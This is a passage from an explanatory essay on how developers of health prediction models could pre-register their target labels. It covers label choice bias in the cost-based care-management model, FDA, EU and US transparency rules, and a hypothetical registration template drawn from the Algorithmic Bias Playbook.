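This is thin evidence that the protocol works. Six students from one university, with no comparison group, worked briefly on a problem in which they had no stake. The researchers supplied the question and the test set and were there to give reminders, which a company filling in an online form would not get. Hofman and colleagues present the study as an initial look at whether people can use the protocol, and it is useful for that. It also shows how much freedom a simple question leaves, because the students produced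 four labels when asked to predict depression. They had no clinical diagnoses to compare these labels with.

### The dispute over weak theory

Hofman and colleagues concede that a researcher can pre-register a model that optimises "a poor proxy for success in a real-world deployment". The cost model's developer could have completed both stages of pre-registration truthfully.

Psychologists have argued about a similar limit for years. Hofman and colleagues cite Szollosi, Donkin and others, who hold that pre-registration often does nothing about the larger problem of weak theory. If a theory is too vague to determine what researchers should measure, writing down one of many possible measures doesn't make that measure a better test of the theory. Szollosi and Donkin also called the distinction between exploratory and confirmatory research "misguided" in the title of a 2021 article. Devezer and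 colleagues, whom Hofman's team also cites, object to claims that using the same data twice is always wrong, because whether it does harm depends on the analysis.

Supporters reply that critics expect too much of pre-registration. In the title of a 2021 article, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn call it a "game changer" but say that, like random assignment, it is "neither necessary nor sufficient for credible science". Hofman and colleagues add that many uses of prediction depend on a trustworthy test score, which pre-registration helps protect however well developed the theory is. They also hope that stating goals early will make researchers think harder about whether the label fits the question.

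The two sides are partly discussing different errors. Pre-registration can expose a researcher who tries five labels and reports the best, but it offers much less protection against a label that everyone in the field already uses. In health AI, the equivalent of a theory is an explanation of why the label should track the construct, and for which patients. "Sicker patients cost more" is a weak theory because it leaves out patients who are sick and can't get care.

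Supporters' best answer to this is that registration makes people think harder, but the student study gives that claim only limited support. Most of the hesitation Hofman and colleagues describe was about missing answers, metrics and the form of the label. Student 4 came closest to questioning the label itself, and would have liked time to register a check of how the chosen outcome correlated with the other candidates. Requiring such a check would improve label choice more than the commitment alone.

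Hofman and colleagues also warn that registration could become an unreliable sign of quality, especially if the researchers who volunteer for it were already careful. They expect registration to matter most where new data are scarce, because daily use will eventually show that a model's test score was too high. Daily use does not expose a bad label in the same way. For example, new claims data would have kept confirming that the cost model predicted costs.

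### Reviewing the plan, or registering only the finished model

In 2020 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS hosted workshops that used a stricter form of pre-registration, usually called a registered report. Reviewers accepted a paper before its authors ran the experiments, and the authors then reported whatever they found. This adds outside review to commitment and disclosure, so a reviewer could object to a label while it was still easy to change. Hofman and colleagues chose the simpler version because anyone can time-stamp a document, but qualified reviewers are hard to find.

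A rival proposal, the "registered model", gives developers much longer before they must commit. In *External validation of machine learning models*, Gallitto, Englert and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary pre-registration suits model building badly, because developers cannot know in advance which of many settings will work. They would let developers explore freely and then publish the finished model, including all its weights and every step of data preparation. Only then would the developers collect data from new people and test the model on them, which is called external validation.

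| Scheme | When researchers register | Must they name the label before training? | Do outsiders review the plan before results exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage protocol | Before training and again before testing | Yes, but they can declare a change before testing | No |
| Registered report | Before the experiments | Yes, if the reviewers require it | Yes |
| Registered model | After training, before external validation | No | No |

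Registering a model before the test data exist prevents anyone from tuning it to those data, which restores the order of events in a trial. The two-stage protocol also allows researchers to set aside a random part of an existing dataset instead. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (Debray, Collins and colleagues, 2023) calls random splitting a weak form of evaluation. In a large dataset, the two parts differ only by chance, so the test gives little indication of how the model would perform in another hospital.

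Gallitto and colleagues note that new data cost money and that only about 10% of predictive modelling studies include external validation. They therefore propose a rule for dividing a fixed number of participants between training and validation. As participants join, the developers repeatedly retrain the model and estimate how much it would gain from more data and whether the remaining participants would be enough for a conclusive test. They stop training when the expected gain becomes too small, or when further delay would leave too few people for validation. Gallitto and colleagues tried the rule on four datasets with more than 3,000 participants in total.

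The rule takes the prediction target as given, and external validation normally tests a model against the label it was trained on. But developers could use the new data to measure the construct more directly, for example by giving every patient in the validation group the same laboratory tests. If they registered that measure along with the finished model, the test could reveal a bad label as well as an overfitted model. They could also complete stage A before training.

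### Registration in clinical prediction research

Registration of clinical prediction studies is voluntary. Collins, Chester-Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology*, recommend that researchers register them on ClinicalTrials.gov or a similar platform and publish a protocol. They argue that machine learning is not too exploratory for this, because researchers can list in the protocol the choices that are still open, so that readers know how much flexibility was planned. They also want researchers to consider fairness when first formulating the problem, by asking whether diagnosis, treatment or outcomes already differ between groups.

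Few researchers seem to make their plans for predictive models public. In *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology*, Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2023) examined 62 studies from 2019 and found that none referred to a protocol or made one available. Some of these studies may have been registered, since a registry entry doesn't require a full protocol, but readers had no detailed plan to compare with the results.

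Dhiman and colleagues could still compare each paper's methods section with its results, and the two did not match in 15 of the 62 studies (24%). Thirteen of these studies reported analyses that the methods did not mention. Of the other two, one reported only two of its five planned algorithms, and the other reported only the "most robust" of four models. The true rate is probably higher, because researchers usually write the methods section after they know the results, so a team that tried three labels and described only one would appear consistent.

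Even researchers willing to pre-register would have difficulty with timing. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* covers 53 studies of models that forecast the course of the disease. Of these, 83% used existing data, so they could not have been registered before the data were collected.

### Accuracy scores that bunch above round numbers

A much larger set of papers gives indirect evidence of selective reporting. Researchers often summarise a model's accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Many researchers call a model "good" or "excellent" when its AUC passes 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, although these cut-offs have no scientific basis.

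White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, used a computer program to collect 306,888 AUC values from the abstracts of medical papers. If researchers reported whatever they found, the number of AUCs at each value should rise and fall smoothly. Instead, there were too many just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and too few just below.

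Repeated attempts could easily produce this pattern. Suppose a team tries five labels, each with a true AUC of 0.78, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.02. Each estimate then has about a 16% chance of exceeding 0.80. If the estimates are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%.

White and colleagues list several ways to inflate an AUC, including changing the outcome (for example, to a proxy for the original diagnosis), dropping patients who are hard to predict, and trying many sets of features. Nobody can tell from the bunching which method researchers used, or how much of it comes from switched labels. Journals might also contribute by rejecting papers with lower scores. But the pattern also appeared in *PLOS ONE*, which welcomes negative results, and this suggests that researchers are responsible for much of it.

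Someone who chooses a label by AUC will tend to pick the one that the records predict best. That may be future use of care, which past use predicts well, even if another label better reflects patients' needs.

### What the checklists ask about the label

Two checklists for researchers and reviewers now cover the label directly. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) says that a paper on a prediction model should define the outcome and its time horizon, explain why that outcome was chosen, and report whether it was assessed consistently across sociodemographic groups. The paper should also describe the model's intended purpose and any known health inequalities. A paper on the cost model that followed these items fully would have reported the model's purpose, its label and Black patients' unequal access to care together.

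The checklist also asks for the study's protocol and registration number, but authors can comply by stating that they have neither. It covers only reporting and does not tell researchers how to build a model. A developer who never publishes a paper has no reason to use it.

Reviewers judge quality with a companion tool, *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025). It has 34 questions, 16 about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. None is about registration, but reviewers do have to decide whether the researchers defined the outcome appropriately and assessed it in a similar way for everyone.

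Cost might pass the second of these questions, because an insurer adds up every patient's bills the same way. A separate item, on whether the outcome matches the assessor's intended use of the model, is more likely to catch the gap between cost and illness. A hospital looking for its sickest patients should have serious concerns about a model that predicts spending.

Moons and colleagues recommend the tool to companies that build models, health professionals deciding whether to buy one, and ethics boards considering proposals for new ones. The boards could raise such concerns before anyone has trained a model on the wrong label.

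## Existing rules on declaring an AI system's objective and changing it

A company that never publishes a paper can ignore the reporting checklists, but American and European law already requires some developers to describe what a health AI system is for and what they designed it to achieve. None of these rules requires a developer to name the label before training, and they don't cover many of the scores that insurers and hospitals use to choose patients for extra care.

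### Changes the FDA approves in advance

In the United States, a company that significantly changes a medical device usually has to apply to the FDA again before selling the new version. This works badly for AI because developers often retrain models on new data. In December 2022 Congress let companies get planned changes approved along with the device, through what the FDA calls a predetermined change control plan. The agency described what a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024).

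In its plan, the company describes each change it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test the change, and assesses the benefits and risks. The FDA's 2025 edition of the guidance keeps these three parts. The guidance is not binding, but a company must follow its plan once the FDA has authorised it.

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company wants to retrain an intensive care alarm to give fewer false alarms without missing more emergencies. The plan sets a margin for how much the share of emergencies detected may fall, and the retrained alarm passes only if the data make a larger fall unlikely. If the margin is 2 percentage points, a confidence interval for the change in that share from −1.4 to 0.6 points would pass, and one from −2.6 to 0.2 would fail. If the new version also gives significantly fewer false alarms, the company can release it without asking the FDA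 again. If it fails and the company can't resolve the problem, the company should record the failure and drop the change.

The FDA can impose heavier penalties than any journal can. If a device's maker departs from the plan, the device generally counts as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seize it or go to court to stop its sale.

A plan covers only changes that the company foresaw. A company that thought of a change later, as the ACTT-1 team did with its new endpoint after the trial had started, would probably need a new application. The plan also comes too late to commit the company to its first label, because the original model has already been trained and tested by the time the company applies.

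### Whether a plan could include a new label

The FDA uses the term "reference standard" for the most suitable measure of each patient's true condition. Developers may use it to train a model, test it or both. The agency asks companies to justify their choice and to say whether the standard for updates will differ from the original one.

None of the FDA's examples is of a plan that successfully changes the label, and three of them suggest that this would be difficult:

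- The maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it as planned, but has to use a different reference standard from the one in the plan. It needs a new application.
- The maker of the intensive care alarm finds that the retrained model can also predict emergencies before they begin. It needs a new application to advertise this.
- A company retrains software that spots misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays so that it also detects collapsed lungs. It needs a new application, even though the new function is just as accurate.

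These companies all departed from their plans, but a company might get a new training label approved in advance if that label measured the same condition better. The FDA's list of possible retraining changes includes a model's outputs and the error measure it minimises. For instance, the maker of an X-ray model trained on radiologists' readings could propose to retrain it on CT results once it had collected enough of them.

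Changing the label from cost to chronic conditions would fit less easily. The developer could argue that the intended use stayed the same, since both labels were meant to find patients who need help. But the developer would have had to name the new label and its pass mark before anyone had shown that cost was a poor measure. A pass mark based on cost would probably have blocked the change, because the chronic-conditions model was worse at finding expensive patients.

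FDA review could still have helped with the original choice. The agency asks developers how they will deal with bias from "historical inequalities to medical treatment access by different populations", which was the problem with the cost model.

However, the FDA would probably never have reviewed the cost model. The agency regulates products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes software for the administrative support of a health care facility, including software for population health management or for predicting future use of care from past claims. An insurer's score may not qualify for this exclusion, which refers to facilities, but it could easily fall outside the main definition of a device.

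### What the EU requires developers to write down

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of systems it classes as high-risk to prepare technical documentation and keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the required contents, which include the system's intended purpose and "what the system is designed to optimise for". Developers must also give the reasons and assumptions behind their main design choices, including assumptions about the groups of people on whom customers will use the system. They must explain why their performance measures are appropriate, report possible discriminatory effects, and describe planned changes and relevant past ones.

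An honestly completed file on the cost model would have disclosed more than a trial registry entry, because it would have had to include the assumption that sicker people cost more. The developer would also have had to report the model's accuracy for particular groups, although it could have measured that accuracy against cost alone.

The developer must prepare the file before selling the system or putting it into use, which can be long after training. The file is meant for national authorities and notified bodies, the organisations that certify some products, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 11 Technical Documentation*. For systems that decide access to public services, the Act lets developers assess their own compliance, so an official may never read the file unless a problem arises. A public EU database will show each high-risk system's purpose and a short description of its inputs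 and logic. A developer could probably write that description without naming the label.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that the EU delayed them partly because the technical standards and guidelines companies needed weren't ready.

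### Which European care scores count as high-risk

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes decisions by or on behalf of a public authority about who is eligible for essential public services, including health care. It also includes assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance.

The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples for these uses that show where a care-management score might fall. It treats a system that helps a local authority ration home-care hours as high-risk, but not one that only identifies people who need preventive care, as long as nobody uses the output to prioritise, exclude or otherwise affect their access to that care. A public health service that used a cost score to fill a limited number of places would therefore probably be using a high-risk system.

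The rules would probably not cover a private insurer or hospital that decides, on its own account, which patients get a nurse. But another of the Commission's examples, a system that predicts a group's annual medical costs to set its insurance premium, is high-risk. The rules would therefore apply to a private insurer's cost model used for pricing, where cost is the right target, but probably not to the same model used to decide which members get a nurse.

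UnitedHealth's argument that doctors make the final decision would not help a developer much in Europe. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), adding a human reviewer does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. The draft allows exemptions for narrow or preparatory tasks, but not for systems that profile people. Predicting a named person's health would normally count as profiling. The Commission published this draft for consultation, so details could change.

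A system can also be high-risk because it is part of a medical device that needs outside certification, according to *High-risk AI systems*, a page by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. This rule would not cover a score that its maker sells as a budgeting tool, unless the score also met the definition of a medical device.

### Model cards in American health software

The US government also certifies health software, such as electronic patient records. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under the HTI-1 rule, developers had until December 31, 2024 to start giving users a plain-language description, often called a model card, of the predictive tools in these products. According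 to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the description includes the tool's output, its intended use, unsuitable uses, and its training and test data.

A description of the output may not reveal the label. A doctor who reads "risk score from 0 to 100, for identifying patients for care management" learns the purpose, but not whether the developer trained the model to predict illness, hospital admissions or cost. A careful description of the training data might fill this gap.

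The duty applies when a developer supplies the tool as part of certified software, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains. An insurer that runs a separate program on its own claims data and sends its nurses a list of names does not have to give the nurses a model card.

Even this limited duty may disappear, because the federal office for health IT (ONC) has proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would "fully remove" the model card requirements (ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). The public had until February 27, 2026 to comment (Mondaq's *HTI-5 The Great Health IT Deregulation* (2026)). The existing requirements stay in place until a final rule removes them, and Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification* advised developers not to remove their model cards before then.

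### The ban on discriminatory decision tools

American law also addresses a tool's effects on patients. The Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) applies this ban to any tool that a hospital or insurer uses "to support clinical decision-making". The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) includes risk assessment and eligibility tools in this category, according to Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*. The ban would probably cover a score that leads a hospital to refer patients to their doctors for a care programme, but it would not cover a score used only to set prices.

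The rule on decision tools was still in force in July 2026. A federal court struck down other parts of the regulation in October 2025, but those parts concerned the definition of sex discrimination (LeadingAge, *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination*, 2026).

Since May 2025, hospitals and insurers have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate. Checking inputs is an odd way to look for label choice bias, which can arise even when a developer chooses the inputs carefully. The cost model left out race but included age and sex, so a hospital would have had to make reasonable efforts to identify it and, on a literal reading, to reduce any risk of racial discrimination too. If the developer had removed age and sex, the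 hospital would have had no specific duty to look for the model, even though the model's rankings might have been just as unequal.

The general ban would still have applied, and HHS can order a hospital to remedy discrimination or begin proceedings to cut off its federal funds. But the regulation has no test for how unequal a tool's results must be before they count as discrimination. These duties fall on hospitals and insurers, and usually not on the developer that chose the label.

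### The cost model under each rule

The table applies the four sets of rules to a cost score that selects patients for care management.

| Rule | Does it cover the score? | When must the developer state the label? | Who sees the information? | Who judges the label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | Probably not, as the score is unlikely to be a medical device | Before sale, for devices | The FDA; the public sees a summary without trade secrets | FDA reviewers |
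| EU technical documentation (from December 2027) | Probably, if a public authority or its contractor uses the score to ration care | Before sale or use | Regulators, if they ask | Usually the developer itself |
| US model cards | Only if the score comes with certified software | Perhaps never; the output and intended use are due when the tool reaches users | Users of the software | Users, if they choose to |
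| US anti-discrimination rule | Probably, if the score supports clinical decisions | Never | Nobody | HHS, which can investigate the results |

The FDA's review is the most demanding, but it would probably not apply to this score. A private American insurer that bought the score as a separate product would probably face only the anti-discrimination rule. If its nurses made the calls without a doctor, the insurer could argue that the score did not support clinical decisions. The same score inside a hospital's record system would need a model card. Patients can lose the same help in both cases, so the difference in rules is hard to justify.

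A hospital can't easily check a purchased model for label choice bias if it doesn't know which label the model was trained to predict, and the model card is one of the few places where it might find out. If HTI-5 removes the cards, American hospitals will still have a duty to prevent discrimination but will lose some of the information they need to fulfil it.

### Burden, secrecy and usefulness

ONC defends its proposal mainly as a way to cut costs. It would revise seven of the 60 certification criteria and remove 34, which it argues are redundant or hinder innovation. For model cards, it cites a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*.

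The complaint about usefulness has some merit, because a busy doctor may never open a model card, just as most peer reviewers of trials never opened the registry. But ONC proposed removing the cards about a year after the deadline for supplying them, which left little time to measure any benefit. A hospital committee choosing which product to buy might also use the cards more than doctors do.

HHS made the opposite case when it introduced the rule, saying it expected the information to help clinical users judge whether an algorithm was fair, valid and safe, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*. Mondaq's *HHS Proposes Rule to Deregulate Health IT and Advance AI Interoperability* describes the requirements as narrow but among the only federal transparency protections for health care AI.

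Developers can name the label in a sentence, but showing that it works equally well for different groups can require new data and months of work. The EU tries to limit the burden on smaller companies by letting them file simplified documentation (European Commission's *Article 11*). The FDA rewards companies that commit to a plan by letting them update their products without applying each time. Developers of certified software get no comparable benefit from writing a more informative model card.

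Companies also worry about giving away trade secrets. The FDA lets them leave confidential commercial information out of public summaries, and in the EU only developers and regulators see the technical file. The worry is reasonable for source code, model weights and perhaps the exact list of inputs, which a competitor could copy.

Keeping information from competitors is a weak reason to hide a model's target. Cost was already the industry's standard target, and California publishes the targets of its own models. Competitors would learn little from reading that a product predicts next year's spending, but this disclosure would alert a hospital looking for its sickest patients that the product might not suit that purpose.

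## A target registration drafted from the Algorithmic Bias Playbook

Existing rules rarely require developers to check a label against a separate measure of patients' health. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) gives hospitals and insurers a method for doing so. Two of the researchers behind the cost study helped write it, and it draws on work with dozens of health care providers, insurers, technology companies and regulators. With some changes, the method could become a public registration that developers file before training.

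### Ideal and actual targets

The Playbook calls the construct the "ideal target" and the label the "actual target". It tells organisations to state the ideal target "before we ever touch the data", because they will judge the algorithm against it.

Finding out the actual target can take some work. In the Playbook's main example, the head of a population health team describes a "risk engine" that predicts risk, and is confused when asked which variable it predicts. The answer, next year's costs, appears only in the developer's promotional material. Asking what decision the score supports then leads to the ideal target, health needs that extra help could address.

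To compare the two, an analyst repeats the cost study's test of whether patients from different groups who have the same score also have the same needs. The Playbook recommends using several measures of need, because each is imperfect. An organisation that finds bias should retrain the model on a better label, collect new data or stop using the model.

The Playbook also asks organisations to record each algorithm's ideal and actual targets and how well it predicts both, overall and for underserved groups. These records are internal, and most of the advice concerns algorithms already in use. A registration would have to add a public date, outside reviewers and a penalty for failing the comparison.

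### Other health algorithms with doubtful targets

Obermeyer and colleagues list six health algorithms whose targets worried them. Besides cost models and the standard grade for knee X-rays, they include these four:

| Algorithm | What users want to know | What it measures or predicts | Why groups may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Severity Index, for triage | Who needs immediate attention | A nurse's rating of urgency and the resources the patient is expected to use | Equally urgent patients use different amounts of resources, depending on race and insurance |
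| 6-Clicks mobility score, for deciding where patients go after hospital | Who cannot live at home without help | Physical mobility and daily activities | Poor mobility is harder to cope with on a low income |
| Missed-appointment prediction, for clinic scheduling | Who will choose not to come | Any missed appointment | Some patients face more barriers to getting there |
| Disease prediction, for preventive care | Who will develop the disease | A diagnosis code on a bill | Coding depends on the doctor, the hospital's billing and the patient's insurance |

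The Algorithmic Bias Playbook rates the risk of bias as high for all six, but these ratings are hypotheses for an organisation to test. It reports that wrong targets were a far more common cause of bias than models that predicted the right target badly for some groups. It gives no counts, and the partners it draws on may not be typical.

The researchers tested the triage index, which nearly every American emergency department uses. At one large academic medical centre, emergency doctors and experienced nurses listed the dangerous conditions they would not want to miss. The researchers translated the list into diagnoses, laboratory tests and outcomes in the hospital's records. By this standard, the index was much better at catching critical conditions in White patients than in Black patients. The Playbook gives no figures for the difference.

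The researchers measured bias differently for triage than for care management. For triage, they measured the share of critical cases the index caught, because a quick assessment in an emergency department uses few resources and missing a critical case is much worse than a false alarm. For care management, they compared the needs of patients with the same score, because a false alarm takes a place from someone else. A developer should therefore register the measure of bias, and the reason for choosing it, along with the label.

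### How labels depart from constructs

A developer can anticipate many of these problems by asking how the data were produced. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) traces how patients' characteristics and past decisions shape the outcomes in training data.

Measurement error is a systematic difference between the recorded outcome and the real one. Diagnosis codes for heart failure, for example, leave out patients whom no doctor has diagnosed.

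Treatment can also change the outcome before anyone records it. Suppose a patient would have had three flare-ups in a year, but a care-management nurse prevented two. A model trained on recorded flare-ups will rate similar patients as low risk, and they may lose their place in the programme that kept them well. Cost can also mislead because a treatment programme can raise a patient's costs while improving their health, as Guerdan and colleagues note. For such a programme, the developer needs to estimate what would happen to patients without it.

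Some outcomes are observed only for certain patients. Write *C* for the true outcome and *Z* for whether anyone observed it (1 if so, 0 if not). *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) expresses the recorded label as

*Y* = *Z* × *C*.

Suppose 30% of people in each of two groups have high blood sugar, but doctors test 80% of the first group and 50% of the second. If the developer counts untested people as healthy, the label shows high blood sugar in 24% of the first group and 15% of the second.

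One of the Playbook's partners faced this problem when it wanted to offer diet and exercise programmes to people with diabetes. It trained a model only on patients who had taken a blood sugar test, then applied it to everyone. In early results, the model disproportionately identified patients of colour and residents of poorer neighbourhoods. But doctors tend to test people who already seem ill, so a model trained on tested patients may be wrong about the rest. The partner therefore planned to send home testing kits to the highest-risk patients who had never had a test.

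Even complete and accurate records may not contain what a doctor wants to know. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, points out that labels describe the care patients received, while doctors usually want to know what would happen under different conditions. For example, developers of skin cancer models use biopsy results as labels. Biopsies are reliable, but Black patients in the United States are typically diagnosed at a later stage, so the data may contain too few of their early cancers. No hospital has records of what a doctor wants to know here, which is the diagnosis a patient would get if the system worked equally well for everyone.

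Tal calls this mismatch target specification bias and argues that better labels alone can't remove it. Tal compares the problem to measuring time. Physicists define the second by an undisturbed caesium atom, which no laboratory can produce, so they estimate how far each atomic clock departs from that ideal and include the uncertainty in the clock's stated accuracy. A model's developer could similarly state the ideal conditions that define the construct and estimate how far the label departs from them.

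### A draft registration

The registration below is a hypothetical example written for this reference, and no regulator uses it. In it, the developer of a care-management model again proposes cost as the label. The numbers are invented.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which adults in a health plan get one of 1,000 care-management places |
| Construct | Serious illness over the next 12 months that extra support could prevent or control, if the patient stayed out of the programme and could get ordinary care as easily as anyone else |
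| Proposed label | Total spending in dollars, added up from all insurance claims over those 12 months |
| Why they may diverge by group | Black patients have lower costs than equally ill White patients. People who live far from a doctor or can't take time off work may also go without care |
| Alternative labels | Avoidable cost; number of chronic conditions that flare up. The developer trains a model on each, using the same inputs, and publishes the results by group |
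| Second health measure | Number of active chronic conditions found in a standard nurse's examination with blood tests. Nurses visit 1,000 Black and 1,000 White patients, chosen at random from those scoring near the cut-off |
| Rejection threshold | The label fails if either group has over 10% more conditions than the other. It passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the gap is within 10%. If the result is unclear, nurses examine more patients. If cost fails, the developer repeats the check with an alternative label |
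| Reviewers | Two patients, two doctors from clinics in underserved areas, a statistician and a researcher who studies access to care. None works for the developer or its customers. They must approve the entry before training and the results before sale |
| Amendments | The developer publishes the date, the reason and any model results it had already seen. Old versions stay public, and a new label needs a new review |

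The second health measure would reveal the problem with using cost as the label. Everything above that line could be accurate and complete, and cost might still look acceptable. The line on why the label and the construct may diverge should make reviewers suspicious, but a developer could argue that the difference is too small to matter. The examination would show how ill people are even if they rarely see a doctor, and the rejection threshold would then determine whether the label must be rejected.

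If the nurses found the same averages as the original study (4.8 conditions for Black patients and 3.8 for White patients), with a standard deviation of 2.5 in each group, the 26% gap would have a confidence interval of roughly 20% to 33%, and the label would clearly fail. A 5% gap would have an interval of about −1% to 11%, so the nurses would have to examine more patients.

The alternative labels are also useful for testing the model. Guerdan and colleagues recommend training on one proxy and testing against others, because a model that predicts several proxies well is more likely to reflect the construct. But all three labels in the draft come from insurance claims, so they could all miss the same untreated illness.

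The developer could also check whether the model tracks something it shouldn't. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes a test for this, and treats a failure as a sign that the problem formulation needs work, whatever the fairness results. The developer of a care-management score might test whether it predicts how easily patients can get to a doctor better than it predicts how ill they are.

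### Objections to the draft

"Serious illness that extra support could prevent or control" is still vague, and a developer could interpret it to suit almost any label. More careful wording would only partly fix this. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists in health care and education about how they choose targets. One, who worked with animal health records, revised a disease definition with vets 20 to 30 times, checking each version against written notes on real animals. The paper suggests testing a model against cases that experts have already ranked. Reviewers could likewise rank 20 short patient descriptions by need before the model is trained, including one of someone who is very ill but rarely sees a doctor. The developer would then have to explain any large disagreement between the model and the ranking.

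A developer could also try many labels in secret and register the favourite. The interviews show that this can easily happen without intent to deceive. One data scientist began by predicting heart complications of diabetes, found them hard to predict and switched to kidney complications. The kidney outcome was easier partly because its definition was closely related to test results the model already used as inputs. The project was meant to demonstrate a new method, and the data scientist said they would have worried more about this in a model for patients. Another would proceed with a project only if the model reached an AUC of 0.7. Guerdan and colleagues found that people often relaxed their standards for validity but not for accuracy.

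They nevertheless oppose pre-registering the target, which they call "akin to blindfolding the bricoleur", someone who makes do with the materials at hand. They would have teams set minimum standards for validity and other criteria before starting, but let them change the target. The draft is close to this, since the developer can amend the label but has to meet the same threshold.

No registry can prove that a developer didn't explore the data first. But the nurses' findings don't exist when the developer registers, so nobody can choose a label to fit them. If a developer secretly explores the data and the resulting label passes, the exploration has probably done patients little harm. A dishonest developer could still repeat the examinations until one set came out well, so the nurses should send every result directly to the reviewers.

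The check depends on having a good measure of need. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes constructs nobody can observe from those people could measure but usually don't because of practical barriers, and it puts detailed assessments of health needs in the second group. Two thousand home examinations would be expensive for a small developer, but less so for a company whose product scores millions of people.

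*RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing clinical models before use, sets three conditions for a measure of need. It must not be calculated from the label or the data used to construct it, it must come from outside the model's own data, and a clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need. Nurses' urgency ratings can qualify, but later use of care cannot, because it reflects the same barriers to access that the check is meant to detect.

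Whether a model passes can depend on how need is measured. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested a model on artificial patient records and required a correlation of at least 0.70 between its scores and need. The correlation was 0.73 when they measured need by the model's own training outcome, and 0.60 when they used an index of chronic illness. They therefore treat a poor result as a reason to find a better measure, and do not let it block a model. Under that rule, a hospital could have kept using the cost model while it looked for a better measure.

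The draft is stricter because a model can't go on sale until someone has made the measurement. This would delay some good models. The examination measures present illness, which is an imperfect guide to illness in the coming year. People who refuse a visit may also differ from those who accept, so the reviewers would need to see refusal rates for each group.

Sometimes the right decision is to build nothing. One data scientist Guerdan and colleagues interviewed had a model that accurately predicted coeliac disease test results. But the patients with test results had already looked ill to a doctor, while the clinic wanted to use the model on everyone who came in. The team found no workable solution and dropped the project.

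Reviewers may share the industry's habits. Cost was the standard target for years, and several data scientists in the interviews justified their targets by pointing to earlier projects. *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)*, by Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues, now addresses the problem with recommendations from a 14-member expert panel. The panel wants developers to examine whether an outcome suits the decision and is equally informative across racial groups.

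People from outside the industry are more likely to question its standard label. *Guiding Principles to Address the Impact of Algorithm Bias*, by Chin, Afsar-Manesh and colleagues, recommends involving patients and communities from the moment a team formulates the problem. They would also need the power to block a label, because in the British liver scheme a patient group's correct objection didn't stop the agency. Shared habits would do the most damage in the choice of the second measure, because reviewers who accepted hospital admissions instead of an examination might approve cost as the label.

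The 10% threshold is arbitrary. Bellibatlu and colleagues also use 0.10 as their default limit for the gap between a group's average score and its average need, on a scale from 0 to 1, but describe their thresholds as starting values that users should adjust. When fairness principles conflict, Ladin and colleagues recommend a process in which the people affected have a say, the reasoning is open, and others can appeal or revise the decision.

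The 5% level for statistical significance is arbitrary too, but trials still benefit from fixing it before the results arrive. The cost model's 26% gap would have failed any threshold reviewers were likely to choose. Close cases are harder to judge, and a fixed limit could encourage developers to stop improving once the gap fell to 9%. To discourage this, reviewers could ask why the developer hadn't chosen a label with a smaller gap.

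### Language models without a fixed label

The draft as written doesn't fit a general-purpose language model, because the developer has no health label to register. The developer trains the model to predict text, then adjusts it towards answers that people prefer. Hospitals may later use the same model to summarise notes, sort messages or rank patients, so a registration filed at training could not name the construct for each use.

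A hospital creates a target when it gives the model a task and decides what counts as a good answer. Guerdan and colleagues describe evaluating generative AI as the same kind of measurement problem. Someone defines a quality such as "helpfulness", turns the definition into rating instructions and applies them to the model's answers. Like a label, the ratings can differ from what users care about.

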